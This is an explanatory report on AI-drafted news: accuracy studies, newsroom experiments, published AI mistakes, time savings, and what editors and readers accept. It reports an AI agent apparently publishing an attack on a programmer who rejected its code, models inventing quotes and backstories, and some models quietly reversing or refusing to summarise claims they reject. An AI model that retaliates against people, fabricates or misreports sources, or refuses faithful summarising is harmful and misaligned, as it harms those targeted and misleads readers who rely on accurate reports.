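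The closest parallel to the Cleveland arrangement may be in programming, where junior staff increasingly check code that AI has written. *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, a study of 52 people by the AI company Anthropic, found that the biggest difference in test scores between participants who used AI and those who didn't was on debugging, meaning finding and fixing mistakes. The researchers warned that people who learn with AI may not acquire the skills they need to check its work. The study was small, and its findings may not apply to journalism. But AI drafting relies on reporters to catch the model's mistakes, so it would be a problem if it also made them worse at catching them.

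Quinn's idea of training new graduates on the rewrite desk is better than his critics might admit. Someone in Newman's job sees several reporters' notes every day and can compare them with the drafts and the published stories. Gorman later moved to the Tribune, so he may not have been especially senior when he taught others to ask about the knife.

The weakness of Quinn's plan is that a graduate who has never sat through a council meeting may not see that "One bidder" needs a phone call. Gorman also had to write the story and found the holes by writing it, whereas the Cleveland trainee would read a model's draft whose wording might already hide them. The desk also opened with one rewrite specialist, so it can't train many people at a time. The plan would work better if trainees spent part of the year reporting and wrote some of their own routine stories from start to finish. The paper would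 then have to give up some of the extra workday the desk was meant to create.

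## How accurate AI drafts are and how much time they save

AI drafting saves a newsroom time only if checking and fixing a draft is quicker than writing the story, so the time saved depends on how often drafts are wrong. No published trial seems to have measured the error rate or the time saved when AI drafts stories from reporters' own notes. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models summarise documents, a small newsroom experiment in California, and studies of doctors who use AI to write up consultations.

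### How errors get into a draft

In Marlow, the invented town that sold its fire station, the reporter's notes include the fire chief's estimate that trucks will take seven minutes to reach the east side, up from four. A model could get this wrong in at least four ways. It could turn the estimate into a quotation the chief never said, such as "response times will nearly double". It could add background from outside the notes, such as the year the station opened. It could attribute the estimate to the mayor. Or it could write that the sale "will cost lives", a much stronger claim than the chief made.

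Language models get quotations wrong because they generate them piece by piece instead of copying them. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tested computer code rather than news, describes how small risks of error add up over a long passage. If each word had a hypothetical 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, a 30-word quote would be accurate 97% of the time, but ten such quotes would all be accurate only 74% of the time. Current models may do much better on short quotes. Training also rewards models for being concise, which can lead them to tidy a rambling sentence that a reporter would leave alone.

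The paper's remedy is to leave exact copying and checking to ordinary software. A newsroom could use a simple program to flag any words in quotation marks that don't appear in the notes. This would catch the invented quote from the fire chief, but not a real quote attributed to the wrong person.

When an AI draft includes background that isn't in the source, that background often comes from the model's training data. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) cites a survey that traces the problem to two recurring causes, weak grounding in the source and too much reliance on training data. The prompt can also contribute. Bay City News, a news agency in the San Francisco area, spent three months of 2025 testing whether Google's Gemini could turn its calendar entries into short news briefs, and told Gemini to look online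 for context. According to Local News Matters (2026), the agency's website, Gemini took a simple advisory about a court hearing for a county sheriff and added a false backstory about confidential records, inmate deaths and a grand jury. The agency published none of the briefs.

Wrong attribution and overstatement are harder to spot, because every name and number may be correct. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the passages it relies on. The tools fabricated a few quotations, but more often they presented a senator's opinion as fact, or described a document's purpose or audience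 with no basis in the text. Because there were only 40 answers, all coded by one person, the types of error are more informative than the exact rates.

### Error rates in recent studies

Many of the most alarming figures about AI and news come from tests in which a chatbot has to find and describe the news itself in answer to a question. The BBC's test, which Jaźwińska mentions in *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools*, found that AI tools often distorted the content of articles. That is worrying for people who get their news from chatbots, but it is little help in judging drafts made from a reporter's notes. Lenz, a site that checks claims, reports that Grok-3 had an error rate of 2.1% when summarising documents and 94% on a test of citing news articles correctly.

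Summarising a supplied document is much closer to Rinehart's proposal. The software company Vectara runs a benchmark that measures how often models add claims the source article doesn't support when summarising it. Several leading models had error rates below 1% on the original articles, so Vectara introduced a harder set. On that set, error rates in March 2026 were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found unsupported content in more than 30% of machine-written summaries. Models have improved since then, but the gap between Vectara's two sets shows that error rates depend heavily on how difficult the material is.

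*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes the most relevant test for local news. The journalist Hilke Schellmann and her team had four AI tools summarise transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York, running each prompt five times. Summaries of about 200 words contained almost no invented information, and three of the four tools did better than the human-written versions. Summaries of about 500 words contained more invented information and only about half the facts in the human versions. Schellmann advised against publishing the longer summaries.

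A news story is often closer to 500 words than to 200, so the second result matters more for a rewrite desk. But a model would probably lose fewer facts from a reporter's notes than from a transcript of a three-hour meeting, because the notes are much shorter and the reporter has already left out most of what doesn't matter.

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) describes a manual review of 983 AI-generated news articles, about 3% of which seemed to contain factual inventions. A quarter of those articles contradicted known facts, and for the rest the reviewers couldn't find a source. Because the reviewers checked the articles against outside sources rather than a set of notes, they would not have counted a true statement that the model had attributed to the wrong official.

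Models newer than Schellmann's still trailed people on accuracy in 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with ones by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Raters who didn't know which was which scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for information and faithfulness, but scored GPT and Claude higher for coherence. The models also followed the order of the source more closely than people did. This would be a handicap in news, since the most important thing at a council meeting may happen in the last ten minutes.

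Models can also misreport a claim because it conflicts with what they have learned. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to summarize 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the model would accept the main claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99% of the acceptable claims as written, but only 66.7% of the others. When the claim involved health misinformation, bad science or prejudice, Claude's failures were usually refusals, which an editor would notice at once. One version of Tulu 3, a model that anyone can download, reversed 46.9% of such claims without warning.

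Reporters regularly have to report false claims. If a parent tells a school board that a vaccine is poisonous, the story should say that the parent said so, and a model that softens the remark misreports the meeting. The test documents, however, presented false claims as the findings of large studies, and a model may report a false claim more faithfully when the notes attribute it to a named parent. On political and moral questions, where the models had no firm view, they mostly reported the claims faithfully.

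Newer models have since replaced all of these and probably make fewer errors. But a newsroom would be unwise to assume they make none, so it needs people to check the drafts.

### How well people catch the errors

Human review makes drafts more accurate. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for medical and dental notes, reports that human corrections cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. That software's mistakes are often obvious nonsense, but a language model's mistakes usually read as well as the rest of the draft. Omissions are particularly hard for reviewers to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

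People may also judge a text by its overall impression. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) used four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. A summary usually counts as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. The researchers had five AI models check each sentence separately. In 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the collection, all five models flagged a sentence as unsupported. A person reread a sample of these summaries and found that 61 of the 78 disputed sentences were wrong.

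In three of the four collections, the average summary was two to four sentences long. If people miss an unsupported sentence in a three-sentence summary, they will surely miss some in a 600-word story with 30 sentences. The labellers had less reason to be careful than a reporter whose name is on the story, and they hadn't been at the event. On the other hand, checking was their only task, while a reporter may have other stories to file that morning.

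*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated output, and divides the resulting mistakes into accepting something false and failing to notice a problem the machine missed. A reporter's memory offers some protection against both. The reporter knows the fire chief never mentioned lives, but an editor with only the notes might assume he did.

A newsroom could make review more reliable by having the reporter check each sentence against the notes instead of reading the draft through. At 20 seconds a sentence, a 30-sentence story would take ten minutes. This seems worth doing for anything about a court case or a named official, but it uses up much of the time AI is supposed to save.

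Review also has to be very good if a desk produces a lot of stories. If one draft in ten contains an error and reviewers catch nine errors out of ten, a desk that publishes 100 stories a week will still publish about one with an error each week. None of these studies measured how often the same reporters make mistakes unaided, so we can't tell whether that is worse than before.

### Three published mistakes

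The Ars Technica case began with a story on 13 February 2026 about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The story attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that weren't in it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of them, about how the boundary between human intent and machine output "will grow harder to trace".

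Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took the blame. Harrison Dupré recounts in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotes for his outline. When it didn't work, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Edwards said he and his co-author wrote the article themselves.

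A basic check would have caught the mistake, since the blog was public and a search for the quotes would have shown that they were missing. Shambaugh found the mistake himself. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) called it "a serious failure of our standards" and pointed out that the site's rules already banned unlabelled AI-generated material. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

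Edwards used AI for research, not to draft the story, though people sometimes cite this case as an argument against AI drafting. The AP's 2026 rules also allow using AI for research. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times later made a similar mistake when it presented an AI summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. A newsroom that bans AI drafting can still publish invented quotes if its reporters get their source material through a chatbot.

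The New York Times book review involved plagiarism rather than fabrication. On 6 January 2026 the newspaper published freelance critic Alex Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. In late March a reader noticed that it resembled a Guardian review from August 2025. Both called a character "lazy" and "Machiavellian" in the same phrase, and FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) shows that their closing passages also overlapped.

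Preston told the Times that he had used an AI tool to help draft the review, and told TheWrap that he had used an "editing tool improperly" on a draft of his own. Neither account explains how the Guardian's words got into the review, though a tool that can search the web could easily have found them. The Times added a note to the review on 30 March and stopped working with him.

A reviewer could have checked every statement in Preston's review against the novel and found nothing wrong. The review also needed to be compared with other published reviews, which neither Preston nor his editors seem to have done. A reporter who gives a model only notes from a council meeting runs less risk of repeating published work, unless the prompt also tells the model to look online for background.

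A summer reading list that included invented books got past the freelancer who wrote it, the company that sold it and the newspapers that printed it. WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books* reported that the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed the list in a special section in May 2025, and that only five of its 15 books existed. The authors were real. The freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted that he had used AI for his research and hadn't checked what it produced, Fortune (2025) reported. King Features, the Hearst company that sold the section to the newspapers, said it didn't know he had used AI, and fired him. Willison (2025) quotes 404 Media's follow-up, which reported that nobody at the Sun-Times's owner read the section before it ran, because the company had never reviewed inserts it bought from King Features.

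The AI wrote the list largely from memory, so the list is poor evidence of how accurate AI drafts are when they are based on notes. It better illustrates what happens when a supplier makes a mistake. King Features sold finished copy to newspapers that trusted it and printed it without checking, and the AP does the same on a far larger scale.

None of these cases provides an error rate. Tobitt's running tracker of AI mishaps in journalism is useful for learning how things go wrong, but calculating a rate also requires the total number of AI-assisted stories. Fifty scandals would mean one failure in 200 if newsrooms had published 10,000 such stories, and one in 20,000 if they had published a million. Scandal counts also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. The total number of stories is hard to establish because newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI (*AI use in American newspapers is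 widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on more than 40,000 news articles and found a substantial rise in AI use, especially in local and college news.

If a desk published 300 AI-drafted stories and careful checking afterwards found no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Measured time savings

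Bay City News, which ran the only newsroom experiment that recorded checking times, concluded that AI saved "little or no time". Gabe Agcaoli, the editor who ran the Gemini test, needed less than five minutes to finish a brief about sports or a community event, about ten for infrastructure or science, and at least ten for politics or the courts. He wrote that he felt like an auditor rather than a writer. For the sheriff story, a second editor spent more than eight minutes removing false allegations.

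The briefs were under 250 words, and the agency didn't publish how long it takes to write one from scratch. Agcaoli also said AI worked well for more than half the items, mainly sports and community events, so the test supports using AI for routine announcements more strongly than its overall verdict suggests. The instruction to add background from the internet also made extra checking inevitable, and a stricter prompt might have reduced the checking.

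Larger surveys also point to small savings. Researchers at the universities of Copenhagen and Chicago surveyed 25,000 Danish workers, including journalists, in late 2023 and the same number in 2024. Waugh (2025), in *Study finds journalists are on AI frontline*, reports that 67% of the journalists said AI saved them time, but only a few minutes a day. AI had no significant effect on the hours employers recorded. Across all the professions, 8.4% of workers said chatbots had created new tasks for them, such as checking AI output. The workers were using older models, and most of the journalists probably used them for ideas and summaries rather than whole stories.

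Experiments on office work have found bigger effects. In a 2023 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people with ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, but the tasks didn't require precise facts. One of the researchers told MIT News that the real-world benefit would be smaller because people also need to write prompts and check facts. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, describes a later trial with 6,000 workers, in which those who used an AI tool spent three fewer hours a week on email. The effect on documents was more modest.

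The closest comparison is with doctors who use an "AI scribe", which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The doctor, who was in the room, then corrects it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of emergency doctors, the saving was about 24 minutes per eight-hour shift, assuming the doctor used the scribe for all 20 patients.

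Quinn says his reporters gained an extra workday a week, which comes to 96 minutes in every eight hours, or four to six times what the doctors saved. A gain that large is possible, because a reporter who files four stories a day may spend far more time typing than a doctor does, and in Cleveland a specialist takes over much of the work. But the figure is a manager's estimate, and the medical studies give two reasons to be careful with such estimates.

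Work can get faster for reasons unrelated to a new tool. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit. Physicians without scribes went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period, so the scribes seem to account for only 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, of the half-minute improvement. A newsroom that compares only its own times before and after adopting AI could easily attribute the whole improvement to the tool.

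AI drafts can make people feel less burdened without saving them time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings from AI-drafted replies to patients, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. A tired reporter may reasonably value that relief, but it doesn't give the newsroom more hours for reporting.

### When a rewrite desk breaks even

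If each reporter gains one day in a five-day week and the desk needs one full-time specialist, the newsroom breaks even at five reporters. With four, it loses a day a week, and with ten, it gains five days, the equivalent of one full-time person. If each reporter gains only half a day, the newsroom needs ten reporters to break even.

This leaves out extra editing and corrections. The last column of the table assumes these take each reporter two hours a week, which is only a guess. The bottom row uses the saving of 16 minutes a day from the study of 8,581 clinicians.

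| Time each reporter gains in a 40-hour week | Reporters needed to cover one specialist | Reporters needed with two hours of extra editing each |
|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 5 | 7 |
| Half a day (4 hours) | 10 | 20 |
| 80 minutes | 30 | No number is enough |

Halving the gain doubles the number of reporters needed before extra editing is counted, and almost triples it afterwards. A rewrite desk that appears to save time on a manager's estimate could therefore lose time on a slightly less generous one.

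Five reporters who each file 20 stories a week produce 100 stories, so a specialist working 40 hours has 24 minutes for each. A reporter who gains a day a week also saves 24 minutes per story. If the specialist needs all 24 minutes, the work has moved from one person to another and the desk saves no time. The desk gains time only if the specialist can prompt, check and edit a story faster than that.

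Agcaoli's figures suggest where that is likely. If an AI draft saves a reporter 12 minutes on a story, it is well worth using for a sports brief that takes five minutes to check. It is barely worth using for a politics brief that takes at least ten, and a full-length story about a council meeting would probably take longer to check. Unfortunately, papers that have closed their suburban bureaus are short of that kind of story.

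Some hours are worth more than others. An editor might reasonably accept a desk that uses slightly more staff time than it saves if a new graduate handles the drafts while an experienced reporter interviews a farmer at home. A serious mistake would count against the desk, since one retraction can take up several people's time for days.

In Rinehart's version, the reporter puts the quotes into the model, so no specialist is needed and there is no break-even number. The reporter would still have to prompt the model and check the draft. If AI cut writing time by 40%, as in the 2023 experiment, a reporter who now spends two and a half days a week writing would save one day. The newsroom would save the specialist's salary but lose the second person who checks the draft against the notes.

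## What editors prefer and what readers accept

Rinehart claimed at the AP that "MANY" editors prefer AI-written articles to human-written ones. If so, they might want AI drafts even if checking them uses up most of the time saved.

A good test of what editors prefer would show them two unlabeled drafts of the same story, one by a reporter and one by a model, and ask which they would publish. Researchers could also survey editors about their preferences, though people don't always know their own tastes. What editors publish is also evidence, but budgets and owners affect it too. Rinehart offered none of this evidence, and in the messages that Tani published, she relied on what editors had told her.

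"MANY" is also hard to judge without a total. A study of American newspapers in 2025 started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites. If 100 editors had told Rinehart they preferred AI copy, she would have had some reason to write "MANY" in capitals, but they would have represented fewer than 2% of those papers.

### Surveys of editors

No published survey seems to have asked editors to choose between AI-written and human-written articles. Surveys usually ask the much broader question of whether newsrooms use AI at all.

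In November 2026 the Local Media Consortium, an industry group, reported that 97% of local media organisations use AI assistants but only 16% have built AI into repeatable business processes, according to Editor & Publisher's *Local media widely adopts AI* (2026). The 97% figure is almost no evidence of who writes the stories, because it could include an organisation whose advertising manager uses ChatGPT to write emails. A rewrite desk like Cleveland's would presumably count towards the 16%, but so would software that sorts invoices, so probably few local outlets have an arrangement like Cleveland's.

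Editors may be franker in private, as Rinehart's account implies. Fortune (2025) described a meeting of news executives under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. The executives mostly talked about internal uses, such as search headlines, translation and document summaries, and most emphasised keeping people involved to check accuracy. One editor used AI to turn press releases into short articles, which human editors checked, so that journalists could do more original reporting. That editor fits Rinehart's description fairly well. The others, who spoke under the same rule, seem to have wanted AI more for supporting tasks than for writing stories.

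In the AP's 2024 survey, which Rinehart co-wrote, news people reported extra work correcting AI's prose, so the survey hardly suggests that they preferred it. But the survey is now old, and it covered news people in general rather than editors specifically.

### How much AI text newspapers publish

The largest study of AI writing in newspapers is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Its team collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram divides each article into segments, estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each one, and labels the whole article human-written, mixed or AI-generated. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a total of 9.1%.

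Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI. Its maker reports a false-positive rate of 0.001% on news, and independent researchers measured 0.08%. The team also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. Even at that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged only about 190 of the 186,507 articles, and it flagged 17,059. Some of the team work for Pangram's maker, so it is useful to compare the results with those of a rival detector, GPTZero. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero gave the same label to 98% of those Pangram labeled human and 78% of those it labeled AI. The true share could be somewhat different from 9.1%, but it is very unlikely to be close to zero.

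AI text was much more common in small papers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Two chains that own small papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, was among the heaviest users even though its rewrite desk in Cleveland hadn't opened yet. Much of its AI use was in weather reports, 81% of which Pangram flagged.

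This supports Rinehart's forecast that papers short of money would turn to AI. It is weaker support for her claim about what editors like, because a paper may use AI to save money even if its editors prefer human writing. Some editors may not have known about the AI text, since only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the sample had a flagged article. The team followed ten veteran reporters who used AI unusually often. The flagged share of their work rose from zero before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, but the data don't show whether their editors had asked for this, allowed it or failed to notice.

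The other 91% of articles are weak evidence against her claim. If most editors preferred AI copy, it would probably be more common, because the tools cost so little. But editors' preferences can change faster than newsroom practices, and an editor who wants AI drafts may work for an owner who forbids them.

The AI articles that editors print may also be less accurate. The team checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. It found invented or false claims, such as fabricated quotes and wrong dates, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. The two groups didn't cover the same events or come from the same papers, so some of the gap may reflect thin staffing, since a paper without enough staff to write a story may also lack the staff to check it.

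Newer studies don't clearly update the 9.1% figure. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested a later version of Pangram on 9,687 English texts by people. It flagged none of them, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.03%. It also flagged 188 of 1,000 recent American news and opinion articles. The team used these articles to compare detectors, not to estimate how much AI text newspapers publish, so the result doesn't show that AI text has doubled in a year.

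*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarizes a study of AI use in news by Ansari and colleagues, who found that AI text was more common in introductions than in conclusions. A reporter who uses AI only to polish finished copy would have no reason to use it more at the top. The opening is where reporters tell readers what matters, so it is the part that the AP reporters who objected to Rinehart would least like to hand over to AI.

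AI use in news may differ in other countries. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimated that language models had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of articles at three Turkish news outlets since 2023. With a share that low, detector errors could account for much of it.

### Opinion pages in 2026

National papers print very little AI text in their news pages, but more in their opinion pages, where outsiders write much of the copy. For *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) ran a month of guest columns from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post through Pangram, an AI detector. It labelled 10 of the 310 columns AI-written and another 40 partly AI-written.

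| Articles | Period | Share that Pangram flagged as partly or fully AI |
|---|---|---|
| News at 1,528 American newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9.1% |
| News at the Times, Journal and Post | Summer 2025 | 0.7% |
| All opinion articles at the same three papers | Summer 2025 | 4.6% |
| Guest columns at the same three papers | August 2026 | 16% |

The last two rows don't measure growth over the year, because the 2025 figure includes the papers' own columnists, who hardly ever use AI, and because Pangram has changed.

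Editors had to say publicly what they would accept after one of those guest columns, by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller, appeared in the Journal on 24 August 2026. It attacked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. Readers noticed phrases typical of chatbots, and Pangram scored the article as 100% AI. Druckenmiller told the politics site NOTUS that he writes everything with AI "for the same reason I use a calculator".

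Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller. Gigot called AI "a fact of modern life" and said the question was whether a contribution "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author had the standing to make it. The Journal said Druckenmiller had not broken its rules, according to *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026). It also didn't require him to tell readers he had used AI, and for that reason *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) calls the decision "an inflection point for the media industry".

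Gigot's position is easier to defend than it may sound. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) compared AI writing to the long-standing practice of busy public figures putting their names to articles written by others, often junior staff or a public relations firm. The media writer Richard Tofel made the same comparison. A newspaper that knowingly prints a senator's article written by an aide can't consistently object to a chatbot on the ground that the senator didn't choose the words. Kennedy, in *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026), preferred a stricter way to be consistent. He wanted original writing or, failing that, full disclosure of who wrote the article, which would also reveal how many are written by aides.

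Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, then asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would do what the Journal had done. None of those who replied said they would (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). The Los Angeles Times lets outside writers use AI for research but not to generate text. USA Today allows AI only for basic spelling and grammar checks. "We are looking for human opinions, crafted and honed by humans. Period," said Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune.

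(An AI system drafted Abu-Fadel's article and people edited it, as a note at the end explains. The article quotes somebody called Fleischer without a first name or a job, which is the sort of slip an editor can easily miss in smooth copy.)

Benton's inquiry is the nearest thing to a poll of editors on AI-written articles, and the answers were the opposite of what Rinehart described. They don't refute her, though, because Benton asked about guest opinion articles at large papers, while Rinehart was talking mainly about routine news at small ones. Opinion editors get free copy from people who want to be in the paper, so AI saves them nothing. The editors also answered on the record, days after the Journal had attracted a great deal of scorn.

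The Journal's decision doesn't support Rinehart much either. Gigot said he would tolerate AI writing from a contributor whose views he wanted to print, which is different from preferring it. His test is also hard to apply to news. A council report has no "original argument", and the closest equivalent is probably the reporter's own knowledge of what happened. A Cleveland story based on Drown's interviews would pass that test, unlike a rewritten press release.

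Some publishers' decisions about their own journalists come closer to what Rinehart had in mind. Newsweek has allowed its writers to use generative AI since 2023, according to AllSides, a site that compares news outlets. McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, gives its newsrooms a "Content Scaling Agent" to repackage stories. A company negotiator told the Bee's union that the tool was meant to give journalists more time for original reporting. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) quotes the company's promise that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", and criticises it for errors. The companies made these decisions, and the editors who carry them out may or may not like the results.

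### Rules that editors cannot easily enforce

The New York Times has nearly the opposite policy from the Journal and prohibits AI in "developing and drafting guest essays". It had dropped the critic Alex Preston in March over his AI-assisted book review. But Albergotti found 12 guest essays in the Times that Pangram flagged as partly or fully AI-written, including one by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency. The Times didn't comment on the finding, and Easterly didn't respond.

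The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that they did not create or manipulate their article with AI "or editing software". Pangram flagged 17 articles there. It scored one, by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as entirely AI-written. Schnell said the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He added that detectors are biased against people who, like him, did not grow up speaking English. Stanford research found this bias in some detectors. ChatGPT may also have changed more of his wording than he realised.

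Megan Schrader of the Denver Post told Benton that her paper screens submissions with a detector, but she is certain the paper has published AI-written material. Helen Jung of the Oregonian had tried detectors and didn't find them especially reliable. She thought it would be hard to forbid ordinary contributors to polish their prose with AI while printing articles by executives' communications staff. But she objected to AI producing the argument or the draft.

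A ban on AI-written text shows what editors want readers to get. Detector results show that readers of the guest pages in the Times and the Post are getting something else.

### What readers say they want

For its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford had YouGov ask people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States how comfortable they were with news made in different ways. 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people. The journalism site Reporterzy.info reported that 21% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under a person's control.

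People accepted AI more readily for work they don't see, such as editing and translation, than for writing. They also expected a larger role for AI to make news cheaper and faster to produce but less transparent and less trustworthy, according to a summary from one of the report's researchers. Publishers considering AI drafting have to weigh almost the same tradeoff, although the savings go to them and not to readers.

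Opinion in the United States looks similar. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they would be less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it. A year before the six-country survey, the Reuters Institute's much larger Digital News Report found that 52% of Americans and 63% of Britons would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI, according to the news site of IBC, a broadcasting trade show.

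These answers are bad news for anyone planning to advertise AI-written articles, but it's unclear how they apply to Cleveland. Respondents might classify a story from the rewrite desk as news made mostly by AI, because AI wrote most of the words, or as human-made with some AI help, because people did the reporting. A survey that described the arrangement step by step would be more useful to an editor.

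People also don't always behave as they say they will. Felix Simon, who worked on the six-country survey, told The Washington Post that attitudes could change if people find value in articles made with AI.

### Experiments with labels

Several experiments with labels on actual articles have found a "transparency dilemma", in which readers trust an article less after learning that AI helped to make it. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reviews this research. One explanation is that readers who see AI mentioned assume it produced the entire article. The loss of trust is greater for political news than for lifestyle or entertainment news.

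The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects how readers respond. In an experiment for *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), people read news with a detailed account of how AI had helped, a one-line label, or no label. The detailed account lowered their trust and made them less willing to subscribe, while the one-line label did about as well as no label. But the detailed account was closer to what readers said they expected from an open publisher.

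Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, discusses what seems to be the same experiment and reports that it had 34 readers. With so few people, a small penalty for the one-line label could easily have gone unnoticed. The drop in trust after a detailed account is more convincing, because an effect has to be fairly large to show up in such a small group.

The result is awkward for honest publishers. A detailed notice fails to reassure readers who would otherwise imagine an unattended machine, even though it explains that a reporter gathered the facts and an editor checked the draft. Perhaps this is because it also makes them think about everything that could have gone wrong.

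A publisher who cared only about trust scores would use a short, vague label or none. Cleveland.com's note that AI tools gave "assistance" is one such label. It is narrowly accurate, but few readers would guess from it that ChatGPT had written the first draft. Prajod found that one-line labels also have a drawback, because they prompt readers to search the text for signs of the AI use that the label mentions but doesn't explain.

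### Blind comparisons

AI often does well when people don't know who wrote a text, and the most striking results come from fiction and other literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (2025), 516 college-educated general readers and 28 expert readers with graduate training in creative writing compared excerpts by people and by AI models. When the models had only ordinary prompts, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers chose the AI excerpt for quality in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. Their preference was therefore a mild average among people with very different tastes. Albergotti notes that even the expert readers preferred AI text after the researchers trained the models further on good human writing.

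In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) offer an explanation for the split. They analysed ratings of 1,471 stories by 101 critics, students and ordinary readers. Most non-experts valued text that was rich and easy to read, while most experts cared more about how a theme developed and how the rhetoric varied. Language models are very good at producing readable text, so their writing does best with people who value readability.

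This evidence suggests that editors, as expert readers, would like AI prose less than their subscribers do. But a 400-word report on a zoning decision has no theme to develop, and an editor with six of them to get through may want exactly what the non-experts wanted. Rinehart could well be right about what editors want in zoning reports, and the editors who answered Benton could be right about opinion articles.

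The blind comparison of summaries by Liu and colleagues is closer to news. Summaries written by people scored higher on faithfulness to the source, while those from some of the models scored higher on coherence. An editor skimming for readable copy might be more likely to choose the AI version than one who knew the source material.

A newspaper could settle the question for its own stories by borrowing the design of *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), in which people compare a journalist's article with AI versions about the same event. The newspaper would take 100 routine stories, have a current model write each one from the reporter's notes, and show editors both versions without naming the writer. It should also ask the reporters which version was correct, because editors who weren't at the event can only judge how well each version reads.

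### Liking the text and minding the source

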